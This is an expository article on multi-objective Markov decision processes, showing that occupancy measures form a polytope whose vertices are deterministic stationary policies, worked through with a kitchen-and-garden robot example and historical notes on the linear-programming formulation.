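# Occupancy-measure polytopes and the achievable expected-return vectors of multi-objective Markov decision processes

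## Decision processes with several rewards: the basic terms

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes repeated decisions in a world partly subject to chance. At each step, the agent observes the state of the world and picks an action. The action earns a reward and moves the world, possibly at random, into its next state. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards which actions to take.

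In a standard Markov decision process (MDP), the reward is a single number, and the agent tries to maximize its expected total. Many tasks involve several quantities instead. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the example of driving software, which has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort. A multi-objective MDP keeps such quantities separate and gives the agent a list of rewards at every step. The agent then ends up with a list of totals, and it is no longer obvious which lists are possible, or what the agent should do if its user wants a particular list rather than to maximize anything.

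### The model

A finite MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions available in each state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The start distribution μ gives the chance of beginning in each state. The discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. With d reward functions, taking action a in state s earns a vector r(s, a) with d entries. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, include the same components in their definition. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) also lets the reward depend on the next state, but this makes no difference for expected totals because r(s, a) can be defined as the average reward over next states.

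For example, a household robot moves between a kitchen and a garden. It starts in each place with probability 1/2, and the discount factor is γ = 1/2. Two metrics matter, food and plant care, in that order.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward (food, plant care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | cook | kitchen | (2, 0) |
| Kitchen | tend herbs | kitchen | (1, 1) |
| Kitchen | go out | garden | (0, 0) |
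| Garden | water | garden | (0, 2) |
| Garden | go back | kitchen | (0, 0) |

Every action here has a deterministic outcome, so the only randomness comes from the initial state and the robot's own random choice of actions. Walking between the two places takes one step and earns no reward.

Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, counting steps from 0. With γ = 1/2, a meal cooked at the first step counts in full, one cooked at the second counts half, and one cooked at the third counts a quarter. Discounting is usually interpreted as impatience, but it is often more helpful to interpret it as a chance that the run ends. If the run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, the discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total up to the end. For the robot, a fair coin toss after each step decides whether the run ends. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is finite,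 so no discounted total can be infinite.

The expected totals depend on the start distribution. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) assumes that every state has a positive chance of being the first one, which holds in the robot's world.

### Policies

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind is a history-dependent policy, which in Jamieson's lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning maps all states, actions and rewards so far to a probability distribution over actions. A robot that cooks twice and then always goes out to water follows such a policy, since it has to remember how often it has cooked.

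A randomised stationary policy assigns each state a fixed probability distribution over actions and uses it at every visit, regardless of what happened before. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh use the example of a robot that collects cans in an office. When its battery is high, it searches with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. When its battery is low, it searches with probability 0.2, waits with probability 0.3 and recharges with probability 0.5. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, the policy is deterministic; for example, the robot might always search when the battery is high and always recharge when it is low. Deterministic policies in this sense are always stationary. A finite MDP has finitely many of them, and their number is the product of the numbers of actions available in each state. The randomised stationary policies form a continuum if any state has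 more than one available action.

A start mixture is another way to randomize, but it is not a stationary policy. The agent randomly picks a deterministic policy before the first step and follows it for the whole run, so it needs a little memory to remember which policy it drew. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) allows this by giving the agent a finite set of internal memory states, which it can update at random during the run.

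The *Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* restates the classical theorem that, with a single reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal. With a second reward this can fail, even when there are only two states. In an example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an agent in the right-hand state can only stay there, and earns 1 under both rewards. In the left-hand state it can stay, which earns 0 under both, or move right, which earns +1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. The agent starts on the left with probability 3/4, and γ = 0, so only the first step counts. The agent must maximise the first reward while keeping the expected second reward at 0 or above.

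- Always staying on the left meets the condition and earns 1/4 of the first reward.
- Always moving earns 1, but the expected second reward is then −1/2, which breaks the condition.
- Moving with probability 1/3 brings the second reward to exactly 0 and the first to 1/2.

So the randomised policy earns twice as much as the only deterministic policy that meets the condition.

### Return vectors

Follow a policy π through one run and add up the discounted reward vectors. The result is the return of that run, and it varies with the luck of the start, the transitions and the agent's own dice. Its expectation is the return vector of the policy:

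v(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s₀ is drawn from the start distribution and the actions follow π. The return vector has d entries, one per reward function. For the robot, its two entries are expected total food and expected total plant care, so it is a point in the plane.

When each policy's expected return is a single number, all policies can be ranked from best to worst. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that when returns are vectors, one policy can be ahead on objective i and behind on objective j, and the model alone does not determine which is better.

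Taking the expectation also discards how the totals vary between runs. If half of all runs end with totals (4, 0) and the other half with (0, 4), the return vector is (2, 2), although no run ever produces (2, 2). Mertens and colleagues contrast a company that processes large numbers of videos every day, and so cares about average power consumption and average delay, with a patient who goes through a treatment once and lives with that one outcome. The return vector suits the company's case. If a user's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the totals, the two cases agree, because the average satisfaction over runs equals the satisfaction computed from the average totals. If satisfaction is nonlinear, for example because it falls steeply beyond some dose, they can favour different policies.

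### Some convex geometry

The set of all return vectors has a definite shape, and describing it takes a few words from geometry.

A *convex combination* of points is a weighted sum of them whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. For two points x and y, the convex combinations are the points λx + (1 − λ)y with λ between 0 and 1, which form the straight segment between x and y. A set is *convex* if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so a solid disc is convex but a crescent is not. The *convex hull* of some points is the set of all their convex combinations. For finitely many points in the plane, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched tightly around them.

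A *polytope* is the convex hull of finitely many points. Triangles and solid cubes are examples. *Basic Properties of Convex Polytopes* (Henk, Richter-Gebert and Ziegler, 2017) also describes a polytope as the bounded solution set of finitely many linear inequalities. The main theorem of the subject is that these two descriptions define the same class of objects. Converting one description to the other can make it much longer. A cube in d dimensions needs only 2d inequalities but has 2ᵈ corners, while the d-dimensional version of the octahedron has only 2d corners but needs 2ᵈ inequalities.

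A *face* of the polytope is the set of its points x at which some linear function w·x reaches its maximum over the polytope. When w is nonzero, these are the points furthest in the direction w. When w = 0, every point ties for the maximum, so the whole polytope is a face of itself. A *vertex* is a face that consists of one point, and an *edge* is a face that is a segment joining two neighbouring vertices. For example, the faces of a cube include its edges and corners as well as its square sides, although in everyday speech only the squares are called faces.

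A point lies in the *interior* if some small ball around it fits inside the polytope. A flat polytope, like a sheet of paper in a room, has no interior, because any ball around one of its points sticks out above and below it. Geometers therefore use the *relative interior*, which only requires the part of the ball in the polytope's own plane to fit inside the polytope. Polytopes are flat when their coordinates have to satisfy an equation. For example, the possible values of three probabilities that must sum to 1 form a triangle in three-dimensional space.

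The *linear image* of a polytope under a matrix M is the set of points obtained by multiplying every point of the polytope by M. For example, when the sun is directly overhead, a solid's shadow on flat ground is a linear image of the solid. Because M(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λMx + (1 − λ)My, the map sends segments to segments or single points, and convex combinations to convex combinations with the same weights. The image of a polytope is therefore the convex hull of the images of its corners, which is again a polytope. Some of those images may not be corners of the new polytope. If a cube is held with one of its long diagonals vertical, its shadow is a regular hexagon. Six of the cube's eight corners land on the corners of the hexagon, and the other two both land at its center.

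### Targets

Much of the work on several rewards assumes that more of each is better. Li and colleagues, for instance, look for policies that no other policy can improve on, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on every expected return and better on at least one. With a non-maximizing target, the user instead names a return vector or a convex set of them, and the agent's expected return vector must equal that vector or lie in that set. Researchers who design agents around this idea call the target an aspiration.

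The Alignment Forum post *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the example of a robot butler that buys apples for a household. The household eats 21 apples a week on average and likes to keep about 5 in reserve, so when x apples are left, the butler's target is to buy 21 + (5 − x). With 3 left, the target is 23. The butler may buy slightly too many or too few in a given week, because apples keep and the errors tend to even out, but it may not treat 23 as a minimum. An agent told to get at least 23 apples in expectation could empty the supermarket's shelves on every trip. If it were told to get exactly 23 in expectation, it could still empty them on some trips, by randomizing between that and buying nothing with odds that make the average 23. The post warns that such lotteries between the largest and smallest possible totals would be catastrophic for safety,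 so a target in expectation does not by itself keep an agent away from extremes.

The household wants apples, up to a point, but there are other metrics that nobody wants to maximize or minimize. The post's examples are global mean temperature, a client's body mass and the position of the agent's own right thumb. The model still adds up changes in these metrics exactly as it would add up rewards, so "reward" here is only a name for the change per step.

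When the target is a set, the agent has some choice in how to meet it. Dima and colleagues give the example of an instruction to buy 10 pieces of fruit, oranges or apples or both, for at most one euro apiece. With o oranges, a apples and a total cost of c euros, the target set consists of all triples (o, a, c) with o, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10. The shape of the set determines the trade-off between fruit and money, so nobody has to specify how many euros an orange is worth. Unlike the robot's environment, theirs have no discounting and never return to a state after leaving it, but the notion of a target is the same.

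The robot's owner might well prefer a target to a maximum, since uneaten food spoils and herbs can be overwatered. Before giving the robot a pair of targets, the owner needs to know which pairs of expected totals it can achieve, and by what policies. There are infinitely many policies, so the owner can't try them one at a time. It is more useful to work with the occupancy measure, which lists the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a chapter on dynamic programming, recommends a rescaled version of it for problems with several objectives.

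## Occupancy measures and the equations they satisfy

To work out how much food and plant care a policy produces on average, the robot's owner needs only five numbers: how often, with later steps discounted, the robot cooks, tends herbs, goes out, waters and goes back. These numbers make up the policy's occupancy measure. For a policy π in any finite MDP, the entry for state s and action a is

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

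where t runs over 0, 1, 2, … and the probability covers the start, the transitions and the policy's own random choices. From here on, μ stands for the occupancy measure and p₀ for the start distribution, which had the letter μ in the previous section. If the run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, μ(s, a) is simply the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s before the end.

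Each of these visits earns r(s, a), so the return vector is

v(π) = Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives the formula for a single reward by exchanging the expectation with the sum over time steps. The return is linear in μ but usually not in the policy's probabilities. In a five-state example from the same notes, the agent picks the first of two actions with probability x in one state and with probability y in the next. The policy's value contains the product xy because the second choice matters only if the first leads to that state, and with more steps the products have more factors.

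### Deriving the flow equations

Write μ(s) for the sum of μ(s, a) over the actions in s, which is the expected discounted number of visits to s. For any state s′, separate the first step from the rest and take out one factor γ:

μ(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ [ P(s₁ = s′) + γ P(s₂ = s′) + γ² P(s₃ = s′) + … ]

The agent can be in s′ at step t + 1 only by taking some action a in some state s at step t and then moving to s′. Because the process is Markov, the chance of that move is P(s′ | s, a) whatever happened earlier, so

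P(sₜ₊₁ = s′) = Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) P(s′ | s, a)

Put this into the bracket and collect the terms that belong to one pair (s, a). Their discounted probabilities add up to μ(s, a). (Regrouping the infinite sum is safe because no term is negative.) The result is the flow equation for s′:

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a)

For each state, the expected discounted number of visits equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted expected number of later arrivals. The derivation does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so the equations also hold for policies with memory.

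For the robot, let c, h and o be the entries for cooking, tending herbs and going out, and w and b those for watering and going back. Cooking, tending herbs and going back all lead to the kitchen, while watering and going out lead to the garden. The two flow equations are

- kitchen: c + h + o = 1/2 + 1/2 (c + h + b)
- garden: w + b = 1/2 + 1/2 (w + o)

Under the deterministic policy (herbs, back), the robot tends herbs whenever it is in the kitchen and goes back whenever it is in the garden, so c, o and w are zero. The garden equation gives b = 0.5, and the kitchen equation becomes h = 1/2 + 1/2 (h + 0.5), so h = 1.5. Counting directly gives the same values. Half of all runs start in the garden, which the robot leaves immediately and never revisits, so b = 0.5. Runs that start in the kitchen contribute 1/2 × 2 = 1 to h, and those that start in the garden contribute 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 because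 they miss the first step. Each herb step earns (1, 1), so the return vector is (1.5, 1.5).

The agent takes exactly one action at each step, so the entries of the measure add up to the sum of the discount weights, 1/(1 − γ). For the robot, the total is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

Many authors multiply the occupancies by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Linear Programming Methods* both define the occupancy as a probability measure in this way. The rescaled entry is the probability that (s, a) is the last pair before the run ends, which is 0.75 for herbs and 0.25 for back. The start probabilities in the flow equations must then be multiplied by the same factor. *Linear programming formulation*, a chapter of course notes from 2026, includes the factor in the definition but omits it from the equations, so the two don't match.

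### Reading a policy off a solution

Conversely, every non-negative solution of the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. The proof relies on the flow equations having only one solution once a stationary policy is fixed.

Fix a randomised stationary policy π. At every visit to s it takes action a with probability π(a | s), so μ(s, a) = μ(s) π(a | s), and the unknowns are just the state visits. Let P_π(s, s′) be the chance of moving from s to s′ under π. The flow equations become

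μ(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ μ(s) P_π(s, s′)

Suppose two vectors solve this system, and let d be their difference. The start probabilities cancel, so d(s′) = γ Σₛ d(s) P_π(s, s′). Let D = Σₛ |d(s)|. Taking absolute values and summing over s′ gives D ≤ γD, because the transition probabilities from each s sum to 1. Since γ < 1 and D is finite, D must be 0, so the two solutions are the same.

Now take any non-negative solution x of the original flow equations, without assuming that it comes from a policy. Let x(s) be the sum of x(s, a) over the actions in s, and define

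π(a | s) = x(s, a) / x(s)

wherever x(s) > 0. Where x(s) = 0, choose the action probabilities arbitrarily. Then x(s, a) = x(s) π(a | s) everywhere. (If x(s) is zero, so are all the entries it sums, because none is negative.) The numbers x(s) therefore solve the flow equations for π. The true visit counts of π solve them as well, and there is only one solution, so the two agree. Multiplying by π(a | s) shows that x is the occupancy measure of π.

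For the solution h = 1.5, b = 0.5, the division gives 1.5/1.5 = 1 for herbs in the kitchen and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for going back from the garden, so the policy is again (herbs, back).

### Policies with memory add nothing

The occupancy measure of a history-dependent policy is also a non-negative solution of the flow equations. Every such solution is the occupancy measure of some randomised stationary policy, so allowing policies to use memory adds no new occupancy measures or expected-return vectors.

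Suppose the robot cooks twice and then goes out to water for good, and that it also waters for good when it starts in the garden. Half of all runs start in the kitchen, and in those the robot cooks at steps 0 and 1, so c = 1/2 (1 + 1/2) = 3/4. It goes out at step 2, so o = 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Watering gets 1/2 × 2 = 1 from the runs that start in the garden and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 from the others, so w = 9/8. The kitchen visits add up to c + o = 7/8, and dividing c and o by this total gives a stationary policy that cooks with probability 6/7 and goes out with probability 1/7. This policy has the same c, o and w, even though its choices don't depend on how many times the robot has cooked.

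In an earlier paper, *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, Derman and Strauch (1966) showed that for any policy there is another that depends only on the current state and time step and has the same state-action probabilities at every step. In state s at step t, the new policy picks each action with the old policy's probability of picking it, averaged over all the histories that lead to s at that step. Induction on t shows that the state-action probabilities agree. The stationary policy doesn't need the time step, but it preserves only the discounted sum of these probabilities. The 6/7 robot, for example, is cooking at step 1 with probability 1/2 × (6/7)² = 18/49, compared with 1/2 for the robot that counts.

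Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, called it well known that stationary policies suffice in the finite discounted case and referred to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, wrote that they knew of no formal proof that stationary policies suffice. Their paper also covers infinite state and action sets and some problems without discounting.

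The argument uses γ < 1 both to keep the entries of μ finite and to conclude from D ≤ γD that D = 0. With γ = 1, the kitchen equation for a robot that always cooks in the kitchen and always waters in the garden would be c = 1/2 + c, which has no solution. Long-run averages and undiscounted totals therefore need separate treatment.

The number of states matters only because D has to be finite. Suppose the states are the integers, the agent starts at 0, its only action moves it one place to the right, and γ = 1/2. The true measure is 2⁻ˢ for s ≥ 0 and zero for negative s. Adding 2⁻ˢ at every integer, including the negative ones, gives another non-negative solution, because each added number is half of its left neighbour. No policy has this solution as its measure, since its total mass is infinite. With infinitely many states, the converse therefore also requires the total mass to be finite.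 Every policy's occupancy measure has finite total mass when γ < 1, so stationary policies still suffice. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states this for a very general class of infinite state spaces, including continuous ones.

### The size and dimension of the set

The occupancy measures of all policies are thus exactly the non-negative solutions of the flow equations. No entry can exceed the total mass 1/(1 − γ), so the set is bounded and therefore a polytope, called the occupancy polytope.

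Before we require them to be non-negative, the solutions of the flow equations form an affine space. There is one unknown per state-action pair and one equation per state. The equations are independent because, if we keep only one action in each state, the uniqueness argument shows that the remaining square system has an invertible matrix. The space therefore has dimension Σₛ |A(s)| − |S| = Σₛ (|A(s)| − 1), where |A(s)| is the number of actions in state s and |S| is the number of states.

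If every state can be a start state, requiring non-negative entries does not reduce the dimension of this space. A policy that picks all actions with equal probability then has μ(s) ≥ p₀(s) > 0 in every state, so all entries of its occupancy measure are positive. Sufficiently small moves from that point in any direction that preserves the equations keep the entries positive, so the polytope has the full dimension Σₛ (|A(s)| − 1).

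For the robot this gives (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 3. Its occupancy measures have five entries, but h, o and b determine the other two:

- c = 1 − h − 2o + b
- w = 1 − 2b + o

So the polytope is three-dimensional and can be represented by the points (h, o, b) with nonnegative coordinates that satisfy h + 2o ≤ 1 + b and 2b ≤ 1 + o.

The formula also gives the number of free probabilities in a randomised stationary policy, which for the robot is two in the kitchen plus one in the garden. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) shows that the polytope also has the same pattern of faces as the set of policies. For the robot, both are prisms, with a triangle for the kitchen and a segment for the garden. The corners correspond to the deterministic policies, as the next section explains.

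The dimension formula needs only that some policy reaches every state, which is weaker than the condition on start states. But the stronger condition also guarantees that each occupancy measure belongs to only one stationary policy. If the robot always started in the kitchen, the dimension would still be 3, but two policies that never send it to the garden and differ only in what it would do there would have the same occupancy measure.

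### State distributions, policies and runs

Occupancy measures are easy to confuse with distributions over states, which leave out the actions. For example, the policies (cook, back) and (herbs, back) both spend 1.5 discounted steps in the kitchen and 0.5 in the garden, but their return vectors are (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5). The state visits μ(s), rescaled to sum to 1, can also differ from the agent's long-run state distribution. Under (herbs, back), the robot is in the kitchen at every step after the first, so its long-run distribution puts probability 1 on the kitchen. The rescaled visits still give the garden 1/4 because discounting gives early steps the most weight.

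An occupancy measure also differs from the policy itself, because it depends on the world, the start and the discount factor as well as the policy. If the robot always started in the garden, (herbs, back) would have h = 1 and b = 1. The map from policies to measures also does not preserve averages. Always cooking in the kitchen and always watering in the garden gives c = 1 and w = 1. Always going out instead of cooking gives o = 1/2 and w = 3/2. The average of these two measures is c = 1/2, o = 1/4 and w = 5/4, but a robot that tosses a fair coin between cooking and going out at every kitchen visit has c = 1/3, o = 1/3 and w = 4/3. The two results differ because a robot that cooks stays in the kitchen and chooses there again.

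As Denardo and colleagues point out, the distribution over whole runs determines the occupancy measure, but policies with the same occupancy measure can produce very different runs. Starting in the kitchen, the robot that counts its meals cooks exactly twice. The 6/7 robot cooks exactly twice with probability 36/343, or about 10%, and one time in seven it doesn't cook at all. Without discounting, it cooks 6 meals on average instead of 2. The discounted averages agree only because late meals count for so little, and the matching policy would have different probabilities under another discount factor. Laroche and colleagues prove a weaker link: any finite sequence of states and actions that the original policy can produce also has a positive probability under the stationary one. The two policies are not interchangeable for a user who lives with the outcome of a single run, like the patient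 in the previous section.

### The link with Bellman's equation

A linear program asks for the maximum or minimum of a linear function under linear equations and inequalities. With a single reward r, finding the best policy is such a problem: maximise Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) μ(s, a) over the non-negative solutions of the flow equations. The more familiar method is to solve Bellman's equation,

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

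whose solution V(s) is the best expected return from a start in s.

The solution of Bellman's equation is the smallest function V such that V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state and action, so one can find the best return by minimising Σₛ p₀(s) V(s) under these inequalities. This linear program is the dual of the occupancy program. Its unknowns V(s) are weights on the flow equations, one per state, and the occupancies μ(s, a) are weights on its inequalities, one per state-action pair. If we multiply each inequality by μ(s, a) and add them up, the flow equations reduce the terms with V to Σₛ p₀(s) V(s), which gives Σₛ p₀(s) V(s) ≥ Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) μ(s, a). So every V that satisfies the inequalities gives an upper bound on the return of every policy. At the optimum the two sides are equal, and then μ(s, a) can be positive only for actions that attain the maximum in Bellman's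 equation. If the robot's owner cares only about food, V is 4 in the kitchen and 2 in the garden, so the bound is 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 2 = 3. The policy (cook, back) reaches it, with 1.5 discounted steps of cooking at 2 units of food each.

The occupancy program is better suited to several rewards than Bellman's program because its flow equations contain no rewards. In Bellman's program the reward is part of the inequalities, so a new reward changes the set of allowed solutions. *Linear Programming Methods* limits a second reward or cost by adding a linear inequality in μ to the occupancy program.

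### Origins of the linear program

The first versions dealt with long-run averages, and a typical application was inventory control. Wolfe and Dantzig (1959), in *Linear Programming in a Markov Chain*, credit the formulation to Alan Manne, F. d'Epenoux and R. M. Oliver. In Wolfe and Dantzig's example, the states are the possible inventory levels, and the goal is the ordering policy with the lowest average cost per period. The unknowns are long-run shares of time. The equations require the share of time in each state to equal the inflow from all states, and the shares to sum to 1, so they contain neither a start distribution nor a discount factor. Wolfe and Dantzig proved that some optimal solution uses only one alternative in each state. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a note in the same 1960 issue of *Management Science* as Manne's paper, proved this for Manne's program.

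Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, cite a 1960 article in French by d'Epenoux as perhaps the first to turn a discounted MDP into a linear program. *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, which d'Epenoux published in English in 1963, presents the method as a synthesis of dynamic and linear programming for the discounted case. Manne and Ronald Howard had studied average costs.

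Cyrus Derman was more interested in which policies one has to consider. His *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962) showed that, for several control problems, the optimal rules lie in a smaller class and can be found by linear programming. His 1966 paper with Strauch grew out of problems with constraints. For long-run averages, a constraint can make a policy with memory strictly better than any stationary one, so Derman and Strauch wanted to know how much memory was needed.

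In *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) credit Derman, and later Hordijk and Kallenberg, with the geometry of the finite case, and extend it to average-cost problems with countably many states. "State-action frequencies" was the usual name for occupancy measures in this literature, and many authors still use it. Altman's *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994) treats constrained discounted problems with countably many states, for which the linear program has infinitely many unknowns.

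Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* followed in 1999. It deals with a single controller who has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput in a network. According to Routledge's table of contents, the chapter on discounted costs begins with the occupancy measure and the "primal" linear program, then covers dynamic programming as the "dual". *Linear Programming Methods* reverses these labels, which makes no mathematical difference because the dual of the dual is the original program.

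## Why the corners of the occupancy polytope are deterministic policies

The robot has three actions in the kitchen and two in the garden, so it has 3 × 2 = 6 deterministic policies. Solving the flow equations for each one gives these occupancy measures:

| Policy | Cook | Herbs | Out | Water | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (cook, water) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (cook, back) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
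| (herbs, water) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (herbs, back) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (out, water) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (out, back) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the coordinates (h, o, b) they are the points (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0.5), (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1, 1). These are the corners of a solid with two triangular faces, one for the policies that water and one for the policies that go back. The triangles aren't parallel, and the three edges between them would meet at (0, 0, −1) if extended past the water triangle, so the solid is a triangular pyramid with its tip cut off at a slant. Its corners, edges and faces fit together as they do in a triangular prism, and only that pattern matters here.

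In every finite MDP with γ < 1, the vertices of the occupancy polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. The proof has two directions.

### Every vertex comes from a deterministic policy

Suppose an occupancy measure x has n positive entries spread over k states. If n > k, at least one of those states has positive entries for two or more actions, and x is the midpoint of two other occupancy measures.

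To find them, look for a vector d that is zero wherever x is zero and that can be added to x without breaking the flow equations. It has to satisfy

Σₐ d(s′, a) = γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

for every state s′. If x never visits s′, this equation holds automatically. The left side is zero because x has no positive entries there, and the right side is zero because none of the actions that x uses brings any discounted arrivals to s′. That leaves k equations in n unknowns. Since n > k and the right-hand sides contain no constants, there is a solution d other than zero. For a small enough ε > 0, both x + εd and x − εd have non-negative entries, so both are occupancy measures, and x lies halfway between them.

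A point x can't be a vertex if x + εd and x − εd both lie in the polytope for some nonzero direction d and some ε > 0. If a linear function reaches its maximum over the polytope at x, its values at these two points average to that maximum. Neither value can exceed the maximum, so both equal it, and every face that contains x also contains the other two points.

A vertex therefore has at most as many positive entries as visited states. Every visited state has at least one, so each has exactly one, and dividing that entry by the state's total visits gives a policy that always takes the corresponding action. In unvisited states, the policy can take any fixed action.

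Textbooks usually compare the number of positive entries with |S|, the total number of flow equations, as *Linear programming formulation* does. This is enough when every state has visits, as in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (Post and Ye, 2012), where one unit of starting mass sits on every state. Otherwise the bound is too weak. Suppose the robot always starts in the kitchen, never leaves it, and sometimes cooks and sometimes tends herbs. Its measure has two positive entries, and there are two flow equations but only one visited state, so only a comparison with the number of visited states rules it out as a vertex.

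### Every deterministic policy gives a vertex

Now let μ be the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy π, and suppose that μ = λx + (1 − λ)y for two occupancy measures x and y, with 0 < λ < 1. Wherever μ is zero, x and y must be zero too, because neither has negative entries. So x and y use only the actions that π takes. With one action per state, the flow equations have a single solution, as the previous section showed, and therefore x = y = μ. The measure of a deterministic policy is never a proper average of two different measures. (This part doesn't depend on the number of states: *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) proves it for infinite state spaces, provided the measure is finite.)

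In any polytope, a point with this property is a vertex. Here μ is also the unique maximizer of an explicit linear function, the expected return when the reward is 1 for taking the action π prescribes and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, a policy's return is 1/(1 − γ) minus the expected discounted number of steps on which it departs from π. Only policies that never depart from π reach 1/(1 − γ), and they all have occupancy measure μ. So every vertex is the unique optimum for some reward function on state-action pairs.

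For (herbs, back), this reward gives 1 for tending herbs and 1 for going back, so the policy has a return of 2. From the table, (herbs, water) and (out, back) have a return of 1, (cook, back) has 0.5, and the other two have 0. Since the next-best return is lower by 1, (herbs, back) stays optimal if every entry of the reward changes by less than 1/4. The entries of a measure sum to 2, so such a change moves each return by less than 1/2.

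Many other rewards have the same unique optimum. For any choice of a number V(s) for each state, we can add V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) to r(s, a) without changing the ranking of policies. By the flow equations, this changes every policy's return by the same amount, Σₛ p₀(s) V(s). Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, credit this kind of adjustment, known as potential-based reward shaping, to a 1999 paper by Ng and others.

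The rewards need to depend on actions as well as states, because a reward that depended only on the robot's location could not separate (cook, back) from (herbs, back), which have the same state visits. Wu and colleagues face a similar limit in their study of a leader who influences a follower's behaviour by adding rewards to certain states within a budget, such as a network defender who places decoys to mislead an attacker. They show that the leader sometimes can't give the follower a unique best response, so the leader's payoff may depend on how the follower breaks ties.

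Wu and colleagues also have a quicker proof that every vertex comes from a deterministic policy. A vertex is by definition the only maximiser of some linear function, which we can treat as a reward function. By the classical theorem on optimal policies, every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, so the vertex must be that policy's measure. The counting proof doesn't need this theorem and also implies it. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some vertex, so for any single reward, some deterministic policy is optimal.

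Here, "deterministic" must also mean "stationary". The robot that cooks twice, then goes out and waters forever, never randomizes, but its measure, with c = 3/4, o = 1/8 and w = 9/8, is not a vertex. The measure has three positive entries in two states, and it equals 3/4 of the measure of (cook, water) plus 1/4 of the measure of (out, water).

### Faces and edges

Every face of the occupancy polytope comes from forbidding certain actions in certain states, with at least one action left in each state. For any reward function r, the previous section showed that an optimal measure is positive only on actions that attain the maximum in the Bellman equation. Conversely, if a measure uses only such actions, every inequality it weights holds with equality, so it reaches the upper bound and is optimal. The face of r therefore consists of all measures that avoid the suboptimal actions. In the other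 direction, any such choice of forbidden actions gives a face, because if the reward is −1 for each forbidden action and 0 for the rest, the optimal measures are those that avoid the forbidden actions.

Suppose the robot's owner cares only about plant care. Then V is 4 in the garden, where watering is the only optimal action. In the kitchen V is 2, and two actions tie. Tending herbs gives 1 now and 1/2 × 2 = 1 later, while going out gives 0 now and 1/2 × 4 = 2 later. Cooking gives only 1 in total. The optimal measures form the edge between (herbs, water) and (out, water), and all have an expected plant care of 3. If the owner cares only about food, no actions tie, and the optimal face is the single vertex (cook, back).

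A face is the occupancy polytope of the MDP with the forbidden actions removed. If every state can be a start state, the dimension formula from the previous section applies, and a face that allows m(s) actions in state s has dimension Σₛ (m(s) − 1). A vertex has dimension 0, so every state has one allowed action. An edge has dimension 1, so exactly one state has two allowed actions and the others have one. The two ends of an edge come from deterministic policies that differ only in that state, and the points between them come from policies that randomise between that state's two actions.

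By the same rule, the dimension of the smallest face containing a given measure is the measure's number of positive entries minus its number of visited states. If a robot tosses a fair coin in the kitchen to choose between cooking and going out, and in the garden to choose between watering and going back, its measure is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This measure has four positive entries and two visited states, so it lies inside a two-dimensional face, the quadrilateral without herbs.

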